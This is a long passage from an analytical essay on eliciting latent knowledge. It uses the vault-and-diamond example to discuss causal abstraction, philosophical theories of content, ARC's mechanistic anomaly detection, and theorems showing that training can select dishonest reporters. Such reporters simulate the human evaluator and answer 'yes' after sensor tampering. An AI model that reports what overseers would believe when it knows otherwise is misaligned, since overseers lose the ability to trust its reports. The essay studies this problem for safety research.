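Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, use a similar test called causal abstraction. They start with a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, and look for a map from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables. To check the map, they run the network on one input, take the part of its state that supposedly holds a certain variable, and insert it into a run on another input. If the map is right, the network's output should change as the algorithm's would if that variable had changed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which this happens.

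A randomly chosen dictionary would do badly on this test. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, if the maps can be as complicated as we like, any network can be matched with any algorithm for the same task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer of the network.
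- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would lead to it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right outputs for the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, because if the internal state always reveals which input the network received, a sufficiently complicated map can recode that information as whatever variables the algorithm requires.

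The experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. In one task, a language model might be given a sentence saying that two friends, Juana and Kristi, found a mango, followed by an unfinished sentence in which Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the name using a variable that records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tried this on language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the models with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. With a complicated map, however, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size, which had not yet been trained.

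They found the same pattern in a small network whose task was to determine whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, either both made up of equal items or both made up of unequal items. Their most complicated maps were over 80 per cent accurate on untrained versions of this network. In both tasks they measured accuracy on examples that were not used to train the maps, so the maps had not simply memorised the test cases.

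In the vault example, suppose someone finds a complicated map from the predictor to the human Bayes net and shows that it passes such tests. This shows very little about what the predictor represents, because a similar map might exist for an untrained network that represents nothing about diamonds. The contributor's argument therefore applies to real networks as well as to sentences, even when the interpretation has to get the effects of changes right.

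The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, however. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the small network, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first item into a variable and computes everything else from there. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even with the complicated maps. They suspect that those maps were still too simple, since the network's state does seem to contain the first item. In practice, then, some interpretations are harder to learn than others.

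Restricting the maps makes a larger difference. A linear map can only take weighted sums of the network's activations, and Sutter and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply when the maps must be linear. In the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. A good fit under a linear map is therefore some evidence that the network has learned something like the algorithm.

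Whether networks store what they learn in linear form is an empirical question. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in a non-linear form, although researchers had found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. This gives people who study today's language models a reason to start with linear maps, but it helps Christiano and colleagues less, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons. They expect the hard cases to be those where a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals. Finding the right translation in those cases would require allowing complicated maps, which would also let a reporter "make up" the structure people are looking for.

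Even with no limits on which maps are allowed, none can distinguish an undetected swap from an ordinary night, because the predictor's state is the same in both. It is easy to construct an interpretation on which "yes" is true both times, but no interpretation can reproduce the truth reporter's answers, which differ between the two cases.

That limit also shows that tests of this kind can't settle how to label the predictor's states. Suppose researchers find a simple linear map that passes every test and has one value when the predictor is in S and another when it represents the theft. They have good reason to reject the Gödelizer's dictionary, and to prefer a reporter that uses this map to one that reads the predicted footage. But they could label the first value "a diamond" or "a diamond or an undetected fake", because the map and the result of every experiment on the network are the same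 under either label.

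## Whether any physical fact makes the state mean a diamond and nothing else

Philosophers who want S to have one definite content therefore consider more than what the network does now. Some look at how it acquired S, some at what would happen if one of S's causes stopped working, and some at what S is for.

### A learning period

Dretske's amendment to his own theory keeps the demand for certainty but limits it in time. As Roche and Sober describe it, the probability of the content given the state has to be 1 only during a training period. For the vault, S means "a diamond" if

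Pr(diamond | S) = 1 throughout training,

and if S carries no more specific information about the pedestal during that time. Later nights make no difference to the content.

Suppose that on every training night guards test the stone and keep thieves away from it, and that on some nights they remove it for cleaning. S then occurs only when a real diamond is there. S keeps the content "a diamond" after training, so the first time someone swaps the diamond for a fake undetected, S is false and the direct translator passes on the mistake.

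Fodor raised two objections in 1984, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a student learning to recognise dogs. One is that nobody can say when learning stops. A child uses a word correctly, then wrongly, then correctly again, and may keep adjusting how they use it for life. This objection is weak for a neural network, because its developers stop changing its weights at a definite step.

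The other objection is stronger. The student finishes the course, walks outside and mistakes a fox for a dog. If the same fox had appeared in class an hour earlier, it would have produced the same thought. So we could just as well conclude that the student learned to think "a dog or a fox", and that the thought outside was true. In the same way, a perfect replica on the last night of training would have put the predictor in S, so we could just as well conclude that S means "a diamond or a perfect replica".

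A defender who replies that the course was about dogs, because a teacher would have corrected the student in class, is relying on what the teacher meant to teach. That intention already has the kind of content the theory is supposed to explain. The reply is even weaker for the predictor, because its forecasts are corrected only against the footage. If there had been a perfect replica, the footage would have matched the forecast, so training would have corrected nothing.

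Suppose two predictors start with the same weights and train in the same way on identical footage of 10,000 nights. The first predictor's vault held a real diamond whenever the footage showed one, but the second's held a perfect replica on 100 of those nights. The trained networks are identical, yet by Dretske's rule S means "a diamond" in the first and "a diamond or a fake" in the second. This is coherent, and philosophers who think that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings accept such results. But the owner couldn't discover what S means from the network and its training data alone, and would also have to find out, for example from the guards, whether the vault had ever held a replica.

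*Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, is harsher, concluding that the appeal to learning doesn't show that misrepresentation is possible at all.

### Which cause depends on which

Fodor's own proposal, **asymmetric dependence**, leaves history out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions, which for the vault come to this. S means "a diamond" if

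1. it is a law that diamonds cause S;
2. anything else that causes S does so only because diamonds do, while diamonds would cause S even if it didn't;
3. this dependence holds at a single moment, regardless of which cause came first.

The second condition reflects the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses. Foxes make people think of dogs only because dogs do, and dogs would still do so if nobody ever confused the two. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog. A bell makes it salivate only because food once did, but nobody wants to conclude that salivation is a thought about food.

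If fakes cause S only because diamonds do, S is false after an undetected swap. Thieves make replicas to look like diamonds, so whether a replica causes S depends on how diamonds looked when it was made. But this is a dependence over time, which the third condition excludes. If all diamonds turned blue tonight, the clear replica already on the pedestal would still put the predictor in S.

Engineers could look for the dependence Fodor's theory requires by retraining two copies of the predictor, one until diamonds no longer put it in S and the other until fakes no longer do. On his theory, S means a diamond only if fakes also stop putting the first copy in S and diamonds still put the second copy in S.

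If the replica is perfect, the second copy can't exist, because a diamond and the replica supply the same inputs. Any retraining that stops one from producing S also stops the other, so each link depends on the other. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make this objection using the two minerals sold as jade, at a time when nobody could tell them apart. By Fodor's conditions, a thought about the material can't mean either mineral, or even "jade", because breaking the link with one mineral also breaks the link with jade in general. Applied to the vault, the theory gives S no content, which supports neither side.

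Fodor's theory does better if the replica is imperfect. Suppose the replica has a faint seam that the camera records and the predictor ignores. Engineers can now train a copy of the predictor to stop entering S when the camera shows a seam, while diamonds go on causing S. That is half of what the theory requires. For the other half, they train a copy on diamonds alone until diamonds no longer cause S. Since the predictor ignores seams, seamed fakes will probably stop causing S too, as Fodor predicts. But the same training on seamed fakes alone will probably stop diamonds from causing S as well. The asymmetry appears only when the engineers use contrasting examples for one copy and not for the other, so it seems to come from their choice of method as much as from S.

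Diamonds and fakes also both affect the predictor through a diamond-like image. If such images stopped causing S, diamonds would stop causing it too. But if diamonds changed colour, the old images would still cause S. By the three conditions, S therefore means "a diamond-like image". Fodor discussed this problem himself. The argument is less simple when a diamond can produce many different images, because no single image is then essential. But in that case there may be no basic law for the others to depend on, and S would again have no content.

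A frozen network with a fixed camera has a complete, though enormous, list of images that lead to S, because the camera can produce only finitely many images and the weights determine which ones do. A defender might say that no complete list of images could replace the diamond itself, because a person can always learn new ways to recognise one. This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't apply to a network whose weights no longer change.

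Another objection from Adams and Aizawa is especially strong for networks. Well-placed electrodes could produce almost any brain state, including one that means "dog", even if dogs didn't cause that state. This is a thought experiment for brains, but interpretability researchers routinely set a network's internal states directly. They could produce S this way even if diamonds didn't cause it, so the second condition fails. Fodor could count only causes that arrive through the camera, but he would need a reason that doesn't already assume what S is about.

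### What the state is for

The height of the column in a mercury thermometer depends on both air temperature and air pressure. The same tube could measure either, and it measures temperature because that is its function. Function theorists apply this idea to states that nobody designed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they derive the standards for content from standards of functioning, which they regard as descriptive. If they are right, functioning is the source of standards that the advocate of disjunctive content found missing.

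On this theory, S means X if S has the function of occurring when X holds. S has that function if selection kept it because it occurred when X held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with rabbits. Some are born with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. Dogs notice these rabbits less often, so more of the rabbits survive and pass the neurons on to their young. The neurons fire at anything that looks like a dog, so a critic can object that perhaps evolution selected them for detecting dog look-alikes. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander reply that only dogs eat rabbits. Freezing in front of a stuffed dog never saved a rabbit, so it doesn't explain why the neurons spread.

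That reply fails for the predictor. Its forecast earns the full training reward even when the diamond is a perfect fake, because the footage is the same. On every rewarded night the camera went on to show a diamond, so the function of S may be to occur when the camera will show one. With that content, S is true after an undetected swap, because the camera still shows a diamond.

The best answer is that the predictor uses S for more than one kind of forecast. Suppose that on 1,000 of the training nights with S, a jeweller later touches the stone with a heat probe in view of the camera. Diamond conducts heat far better than glass, and when the predictor is in S, it forecasts that the probe's needle will jump. Ten of the stones are glass, so the forecast is right 990 times and wrong ten times. Diamonds produced all 990 successes, and the fakes only added to the loss. As in the rabbit example,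 this supports the content "a diamond". With that content, S is false after a swap for glass, even on a night without a jeweller.

In his reply about the rabbits, Nicholas Agar suggests that the neurons mean something like "a predator with such and such features". Likewise, S might mean "a stone that looks like a diamond and conducts heat like one". Moissanite, another gemstone, passes for diamond on many heat probes, so S could still be true after someone swapped the diamond for moissanite. Developers can add other tests to the training footage, and each kind of test rules out another kind of fake. Even if the replacement were an atom-for-atom copy, which would be a diamond but not the owner's, the original would be somewhere else, and a predictor that also forecasts the street cameras could be wrong about that.

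On a function theory, S can be false after many undetected swaps. How closely S's content matches "a diamond" depends on how varied the predictor's training was. The 2021 set-up requires the predictor to forecast only footage of the room, so S's content could be very coarse. Developers who want a predictor with beliefs about diamonds have a reason to make it forecast the guards' test results as well.

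One standard objection to function theories is much weaker for trained networks. Fodor doubted that natural selection could act on anything as fine as the firing of particular neurons, since brains are plastic and differ so much from one another. Training changes a network's weights directly, so it is much easier to believe that it shaped S. But even if it did, that doesn't settle which description of S's causes mattered.

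### What makes acting on the state succeed

Use-based theories, such as Millikan's, explain what S means by what S leads to. On these theories, S means the condition under which acting on S succeeds. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) illustrates Millikan's view with a state that food causes. The state was useful to an animal's ancestors because the food nourished them, so on this view its content is "a good source of nutrients".

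The meaning of S in the vault case depends on who acts on it. The predictor uses S only to forecast footage. S occurs on 96 of a hundred nights, and the forecast succeeds on all of them, so its condition of success is "a diamond or an undetected fake". The owner acts on S by going to bed instead of calling the police, which succeeds only on the 95 of those nights when there is a diamond. For the owner's action, S therefore means "a diamond", and it is false on the remaining night, after the undetected swap.

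The obvious objection is that the second content comes from the owner. S means "a diamond" because people have decided to use it that way, just as they have with a red octagon and "stop". Causal theorists want to explain how thoughts could have content before anybody made such a decision, and the owner's wishes don't help explain that.

The owner of a vault can still adopt the convention that S is a mistake whenever there is no diamond, much as people call a voltmeter's reading wrong, because the owner isn't trying to explain how thought began. The drawback is that this mistake is a failure to meet the owner's standard, which the predictor's own computation may not reflect. The owner could adopt a similar convention for the predicted footage and call the footage mistaken after a detected swap, even though the predictor forecast the footage correctly and represented the theft elsewhere.

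Other philosophers explain a state's meaning by everything the state does, including the inferences that lead to it and from it. A critic argues that these role-based theories have the same problem as the crude causal theory, because if every use of a concept helps determine its meaning, no use can be a misuse. Some theorists respond by adding reference as a second factor. The critic thinks their unstated purpose is to make error possible, and that they fail because, when role and reference conflict, there is no way to decide which should prevail without begging the question.

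S makes the predictor forecast that the needle will jump under the heat probe, which fits the meaning "diamond". But glass fakes also cause S, which fits the meaning "diamond or glass fake". If S's role determines its meaning, then S was false when the glass fake produced it. If its causes determine its meaning, then S was true and the mistaken forecast about the needle is left unexplained. A two-factor theory needs a rule for choosing between role and causes, and choosing whichever one allows error doesn't explain error.

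### Seven signs of knowledge

The informal signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list don't depend on any theory of content. The list below gives the result for each sign after an undetected swap, when the reporter answers "yes" and the better answer is "no".

| Sign that the model knew the better answer | After an undetected swap |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the real world | Present |
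| The two answers are very different | Present |
| That thing has observable effects which people roughly understand | Present |
| The model understands how people talk about it, hypothetical cases included | Can be present |
| The best forecast depends on it | Present if the alternative to a diamond is an empty pedestal, absent if it is a perfect fake |
| A feature of the computation tracks it, and this lowers the loss | Present, since there is a diamond on 95 of the 96 nights with S |
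| On this input, the forecast scores better than it would if the answer given had been right | Absent |

The last sign is missing, as before, so the list gives no reason to accuse the predictor of knowing about the theft.

An ordinary night is a harder case. Suppose the diamond is there, the reporter wrongly answers "no", and we ask whether the predictor knew better. The last sign requires the forecast to score better than it would have in a world where "no" was right. If we compare with a world where the pedestal is empty, the sign is present, because the forecast would have failed badly there. If we compare with a world where a perfect fake sits on the pedestal, the sign is absent, because the forecast would have scored the same. Christiano and colleagues specify only "some kind of counterfactual", so whether the predictor ever knows that the diamond is there depends on which alternatives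 we take seriously, much as Dretske's theory depends on what counts as a fixed background fact.

What the signs test also depends on the owner's question. If the owner asks about a diamond, they test how well S tracks a diamond. If the owner asked about "a diamond or an undetected fake", the match would be even better, on 96 nights out of 96. So the signs can help to show that the predictor has information about what somebody asked, but they can't establish which of the two S is about. Until someone solves the problem, Christiano and colleagues leave the final decision to human judgment.

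### Whether a representation must be able to misrepresent

Some researchers count something as a representation only if it could be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for deciding when a probe has found a language model's representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them in the right way for its task, and they must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property.

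Herrmann and Levinstein adopt counterparts of the first two and call the third redundant for their purposes. They argue that a model with a representation of truth could assign the wrong truth value to a claim, which would be misrepresentation. Testing for use already involves switching truth values to see the effect. For instance, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true so that they marked it as false, then checked whether the model got worse at judging the statement.

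This is convincing for a language model that evaluates sentences. English speakers have already settled what "Paris is in France" means, so marking it "false" is a mistake. But S comes with no sentence, so we need to know which claim S represents before we can say it has the wrong truth value, and redundancy doesn't help us find that out.

Harding's requirement that a state be able to misrepresent also doesn't settle whether S means "a diamond" or "a diamond or an undetected fake". Suppose an engineer writes S into the network on a night when the pedestal is empty. The predictor forecasts a diamond, but the camera shows bare velvet. S is false on either reading, because neither a diamond nor a fake is there, so both readings meet the requirement. The requirement rules out only a content that expands to include every new cause of S, even "or an engineer's intervention". Anyone who insists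 that S is never false has to accept that kind of content.

### A predictor trained only on fakes

So far the predictor has been mistaken only occasionally. Mendelovici argues that a theory should also allow for **reliable misrepresentation**. A representation reliably misrepresents a property when it attributes the property to things that mostly or all lack it, and would do so again in the same circumstances. Colour may be an example. If nothing has the colours we see, our experience of a red car is wrong every time, but we can still use it to find the car in a car park.

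Mendelovici compares this with a school test that is reliable but not valid, meaning that it gives a pupil the same score each time without measuring what it is meant to measure. The scores stay steady because they track something else, perhaps the parents' income, and people misread what they show.

Theories that explain content by causes or correlations have trouble accounting for a state that is always wrong. To allow for occasional error, they pick out special conditions that determine content, such as a learning period or the circumstances in which a state helped its owner. Error is impossible by definition under those conditions. But a state that is always wrong would be wrong under them too, and it could still be useful, as seeing the car as coloured is.

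Suppose the owner kept the diamond in a bank throughout training, while a perfect replica sat on the pedestal, and the real diamond arrived only afterwards. The theories then give these results.

| Theory | What S means | The training nights | The first night with the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning period | "A fake" | True | False |
| Asymmetric dependence | No content, since neither cause depends on the other in one direction only | Neither | Neither |
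| Function, trained on footage alone | "The camera will show a diamond" | True | True |
| Use, judged by the owner's success | "A diamond" | False | True |

The predictor is wrong throughout training only in the last row, and that result comes from the owner's purposes. In the first row, oddly, the predictor makes its first mistake on the night the diamond finally arrives, when it takes the diamond for a fake.

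A supporter of the causal theories can question whether this predictor ever represented diamonds. It had never been exposed to one, and perhaps its state means "a fake" or "that sort of stone". This is a good reply if the network learned everything from this one vault. It is less persuasive if the network learned about diamonds from millions of other videos before its developers trained it further on the vault. In that case, the predictor seems to have already had a representation of diamonds and to misapply it every night.

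But the causal theories can allow for that case. The content could come from the earlier videos, so the network could be wrong every night in the vault. Mendelovici also notes that a theorist may apply the causal account only to simple representations and let complex ones get their content from their parts. A network could then combine "carbon", "crystal" and "transparent" into a representation of diamonds before seeing one. The theories still rule out consistent error in a simple representation under the conditions that give it its content. Mendelovici doesn't argue that such errors actually occur, only that a theory of content shouldn't rule them out in advance.

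An owner has a practical reason to agree, because training does not protect against errors it never penalises. A theory that makes the predictor's beliefs on the training nights correct by definition would hide such errors.

### Comparing the reasons behind predictions

None of these proposals is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is no commonly agreed way to separate the causes that determine content from the rest without already assuming some content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes indeterminacy as an objection that has led people to think the whole project of explaining content in natural terms might fail. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that neither information-based nor function-based theories pick out content as fine-grained as we assume the content of thoughts to be.

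Part of the trouble may be that people expect one fact to solve several problems. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, argue that "the disjunction problem" names several related problems that needn't share a solution. In the vault, varied training gives a reason to exclude glass fakes from what S means, but it doesn't explain why the plans that the search considers are also excluded.

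The owner may not need a theory of content. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues already focused largely on why things look as they do. If someone secretly replaces a chair at 7:05 with one chosen to look identical, it is wrong to say at 7:06 that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation is wrong even if it is unclear whether this is "the same chair", as it might be if someone replaced the chair piece by piece.

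The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) turns this into a method called **mechanistic anomaly detection**. Researchers collect cases in which the predicted footage shows the diamond staying put because it really does. They look for an explanation of these predictions in terms of the network's weights and the kinds of input it receives. When the network predicts a safe diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation covers that prediction. If it doesn't, the prediction is an anomaly.

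One of the Center's test problems uses the Game of Life on a 100-by-100 grid, with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In training, whenever the second sensor registers a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider (a pattern that moves diagonally) has travelled from the first to the second. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. The method should detect that the readings have a different explanation, without anyone having to decide what any state of the network means.

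This is promising for detected swaps, where the predictor represents the theft and so reaches its forecast differently. After an undetected swap, the predictor's inputs and computation are the same as on an ordinary night, so the usual explanation still applies. The method therefore reports that all is normal, just as the direct translator would report a diamond.

The Center does not claim more than this, although it seems to at first. It considers a robber who leaves a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom, and concludes that the usual explanation still fails. Normally the atoms stay in place because they form a stable arrangement that withstands small disturbances. Here somebody engineered a huge disturbance that left everything looking the same. This is a real difference in what happened in the vault, but it shows up in the network only if the network modelled the disturbance.

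The same ambiguity affects a suggestion about what theft is. The Center finds it plausible to define the robber's action as "not stealing the diamond" if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason. This is sensible if the reason is a chain of events in the room, because the diamond has then stayed where it was. If the reason is the network's computation, an undetected swap does not count as theft, and the disjunctive content returns in another form. The owner needs the first reading, but the method examines the computation.

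So the approach avoids the question of content as long as the predictor is right. It also depends on someone choosing cases where the diamond really stayed, which serve the same purpose as Dretske's learning period. The old objection about the fox in the classroom therefore applies here too. If some of those cases had contained perfect replicas, the explanation in terms of the network would be the same, and it would not settle whether "normal" meant "with a diamond" or "with a diamond or a good fake".

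"Normal" is hard to define even for plans that the predictor understands. A former member of the Center imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in the original cases. The vault's AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond drops back onto its pedestal. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the method may raise a false alarm.

The Center's proposed answer is that sensor tampering is fragile. If someone leaves out half the steps of a plan that doctors two cameras, one may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Leaving out half the steps of an honest plan may lose the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. The former member doubts that this idea connects well with the rest of the programme, and points out that an honest plan to defend the cameras against a thief's tampering would look just as fragile.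 Fragility also doesn't help with a perfect replica that a thief brings from outside, because every camera correctly shows the one object on the pedestal.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center gave about a third of its research to defining explanations and another third to using them for anomaly detection. Its aims have since narrowed. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) report a shift towards understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. They start from a scheme in which a detector labels outputs as catastrophic or not, and developers search for inputs that trigger it while training the model to avoid such outputs. The content question still arises for the detector, which has to recognise when a diamond has been stolen and might itself mistake a replica for the diamond.

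The first results concern very simple networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a randomly initialised network without running it, and for wide networks this method is more accurate than sampling. Hilton compares the aim of handling every trained network to a proof by induction, in which this method is part of the base case, and expects the inductive step to be much harder. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the step the Center hopes for, in which researchers would watch training for structure as it forms, use that structure to estimate how often the finished model would fail catastrophically, and then train against the estimate. This could reveal a risk even if no test had produced a failure.

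Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, describes its programme in *Returning to ARC* (2026) as two bets: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that people can find such explanations for neural networks with reasonable resources. He thinks the first is very likely to be true and the second has a less than even chance. He gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would let people train models according to the causes of what they observe, which was the idea behind asking whether a diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. But the Center has not spent much time on that idea recently, because Christiano expects that finding explanations at all will be harder.

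## Whether training can select a reporter that passes on mistakes

Without such explanations, developers have to select a reporter mainly by rewarding its answers. They can reward true answers whenever somebody knows what happened in the vault, but they can't directly reward answers that match the predictor's beliefs, because they can't yet read those beliefs from the network. So it matters whether rewarding true answers can produce a reporter that says what the predictor believes.

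### Labels from the person who played the trick

Of the strategies Christiano and colleagues consider, having a person operate the vault and label the result comes closest to rewarding truth. When the operator exploits a weakness that the onlookers don't think to check, the label is still "no diamond", and the human simulator loses reward for answering "yes".

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 nights. The diamond stays in place on 700, and on 190 the operator removes it so crudely that anyone can tell. On 100 nights the operator's trick fools the onlookers but not the predictor. On the last ten the operator leaves a fake that fools the predictor too. Six of those fakes come with a scratch on the display case, which the predictor records but does not use. Five reporters would score as follows.

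| Reporter | 890 plain nights | 100 tricks that fool only onlookers | 10 tricks that also fool the predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 890 | 0 | 0 | 890 |
| Reporter that checks for every trick a person could think of | 890 | 100 | 0 | 990 |
| Direct translator | 890 | 100 | 0 | 990 |
| Translator that has also learned what scratches mean | 890 | 100 | 6 | 996 |
| Reporter that also reads a scale under the pedestal | 890 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

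The operator's labels work, since the human simulator now scores 100 less than the translator. But a reporter that checks for every trick a person could think of scores the same as the translator. It fails later, when the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people don't know. No operator could plan that trick, and Christiano and colleagues point out that an operator who stumbled on it would be as surprised as the onlookers.

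The translator loses reward for translating correctly on the ten nights when the predictor is fooled, which is a different problem. The loss does no harm if every reporter can use only the predictor's state and that state is exactly the same as on an ordinary night, because a reporter that switched its answer for that state to "no" would be right on ten more nights but wrong on 700 more. If reporters give probabilities, though, training on true labels pushes the probability of "yes" for that state towards 700/710, or about 98.6 per cent, however confident the predictor is.

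The loss matters when something other than the scale reveals the fake. Suppose the scale reads correctly on all 1,000 nights and the predictor has no access to it. A reporter that reads only the scale then gets a perfect score. If a thief later leaves a fake of the right weight and the predictor represents the theft, this reporter answers "yes", while the translator would have answered "no". Rewarding true answers has therefore selected a reporter that does worse than the translator in the case people wanted a reporter for.

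### The filtering circle

On a night when the predictor is wrong, a true label has the same effect on the reporter's training as a labelling mistake. Christiano and colleagues expect that a method which favours the honest reporter on perfect data would still do so if the people supplying the labels made a small enough share of errors. If 10,000 cases were enough to train that reporter, for example, the method could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Here the rate is one in 100, and more careful labelling won't lower it because the labels are already right. It would fall only if the predictor were wrong less often.

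Developers could delete the ten nights, but to find them they need to know what the predictor believed, which is what they want the reporter for. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the few cases that have an outsized influence on the reporter, then discarding them or relabelling them more carefully. Relabelling would correct an operator's slip, but it would leave the labels on the ten fakes unchanged because those labels were already right.

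Deleting the labels that contradict the current reporter can make matters worse. If training has so far produced a human simulator, 110 labels contradict it: the ten that the developers want to delete and the 100 that show it is wrong. If the developers delete all 110, the human simulator matches all of the remaining 890. If training has already produced a direct translator, only the ten labels contradict it, but the developers already have the reporter they wanted.

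Suppose they somehow delete exactly the right ten nights. The translator, the truth reporter and the reporter that reads only the scale then give the same answers on all 990 remaining nights, so the labels don't favour any of them. Keeping the ten nights would favour reporters with outside information. Changing their labels to "yes" would favour the translator, but that requires the same knowledge of the predictor's beliefs as deleting the right nights.

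Developers can partly escape this circle. They can withhold the scale's reading from the reporter, and they can identify some mistakes without a reporter. If an operator plants a perfect replica before the opening footage, the operator knows that the predictor gets the same inputs as on an ordinary night and so holds the same beliefs. Experimenters can also implant a false belief in a language model, so that they know beforehand what it is. On the six nights with a scratch, however, the inputs do differ, and none of these methods shows whether the predictor understood the difference.

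### Why rewarding truth can still produce honesty

Friedl and colleagues have an argument that the ten nights matter less than they seem to. Suppose that after each match an infallible video review checks the referee who trusts good linesmen, and the referee earns a reward for every correct call. If a correct answer earns 1 and a false one 0, the reward that the referee expects from answering y is

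1 × Pr_A(Y = y | e) + 0 × Pr_A(Y ≠ y | e) = Pr_A(Y = y | e).

The referee's expected reward is highest when they report the value they think most probable, which is the honest answer. They still lose reward when the linesmen are wrong, but they couldn't have expected to do better by answering differently.

The argument works for an agent that chooses its answers by consulting its own beliefs. But training keeps whatever behavior earned reward, whether or not the agent expected it to. The referee who wrongly suspects bribery keeps losing reward by ignoring the linesmen's flags. More training might teach this referee to trust the linesmen. It might also teach the referee to follow the flags while still believing in the bribes, since that earns the same reward. The referee's calls would then be true, but dishonest because the referee doesn't believe them.

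In the vault example, training can easily produce a reporter that corrects the predictor's mistake instead of passing it on. If developers freeze the predictor and train only the reporter, the reporter can learn to answer "no" when there is a scratch, while the predictor still treats the fake as a diamond. Rewarding true answers therefore yields reports of the predictor's beliefs when the reporter can't use the evidence better than the predictor does. The reporter has little room to improve on a predictor that already uses its evidence well, so the method works best where the predictor's beliefs are rarely wrong.

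Economists and statisticians have long designed payments that give forecasters an incentive to state their real probabilities. Friedl and colleagues explain that this doesn't solve the problem, because such a payment works only when somebody makes it, and the owner wants honest answers on later nights when nobody will check or pay.

### Evaluators who make mistakes

So far the evaluator has known the truth. Friedl and colleagues also prove two theorems about an evaluator who has to guess. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.

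Write E for the evaluator's answer to a question about Y, with e and Pr\* again standing for the agent's observations and the true probability. The evaluator makes a **learnable mistake** if, in some training condition, the most probable value of E given e differs from the most probable value of Y given e:

argmax_y Pr\*(E = y | e) ≠ argmax_y Pr\*(Y = y | e).

Theorem 5.1 is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it simulates the evaluator.

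Suppose an onlooker supplies the labels and the plan exploits a weakness that onlookers rarely check. Given what the agent observes, there is a 95 per cent chance that the diamond is gone and a 90 per cent chance that the onlooker will say it is there. Answering "yes, the diamond is there" has an expected reward of 0.9, and answering "no" has 0.1. A robustly capable agent chooses "yes" for the higher expected reward. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, it also has a nearly correct model of its environment, so it believes the diamond is gone.

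The result has the same restrictions on the environment and the agent as that theorem. The last step of the proof also cites the result on when honest and true answers coincide, which requires the observations to settle the question. The argument does not need a requirement this strong, because even when the probabilities are 95 per cent and 5 per cent, a nearly correct model rates the right answer as more likely.

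The ten nights in the example are not learnable mistakes. The operator's labels are true, and if the predictor's inputs are the same as on an ordinary night, "yes" is both the most likely label and the most likely truth. Theorem 5.1 is therefore a reason to distrust onlookers' labels, but not to expect that an operator who knows the truth will train a dishonest reporter. The theorem doesn't cover the scratch either, because a predictor that ignores good evidence isn't robustly capable.

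Theorem 5.2 applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. If the evaluator would make mistakes in other conditions, and the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training conditions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof generalises the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. It compares two reward functions, one that rewards the answer most probably true given what the agent observes and one that rewards matching the evaluator. While the evaluator is right, the same policies are best under both, so an indifferent strategy may output an agent that pursues the evaluator's approval even where the evaluator is wrong. The same reasoning applies to the 990 filtered nights, where one reward would be for answers that match the predictor's belief and the other for answers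 that are true.

Friedl and colleagues call a strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either one. The theorem thus limits what developers can guarantee from behaviour, but it does not give the probability that training will go wrong. Real training methods probably favour some agents over others that behave identically. Developers would have to show that their method favours the honest agent, or else use something besides answers to ordinary questions.

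### Rewarding answers about an altered predictor

In Demski's proposal, the reporter alters the predictor and then answers questions about it. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that it thought handled every counterexample it had listed by then, and Demski's was the only winner of its kind.

People might start from a night when the diamond clearly stays in place, and ask the reporter for the smallest change to the predictor's state that would make the reporter answer "the diamond is gone" without changing the predicted footage. When they then question the reporter about the altered state, they know which answer to reward, however complicated the theft is, because they asked for a theft.

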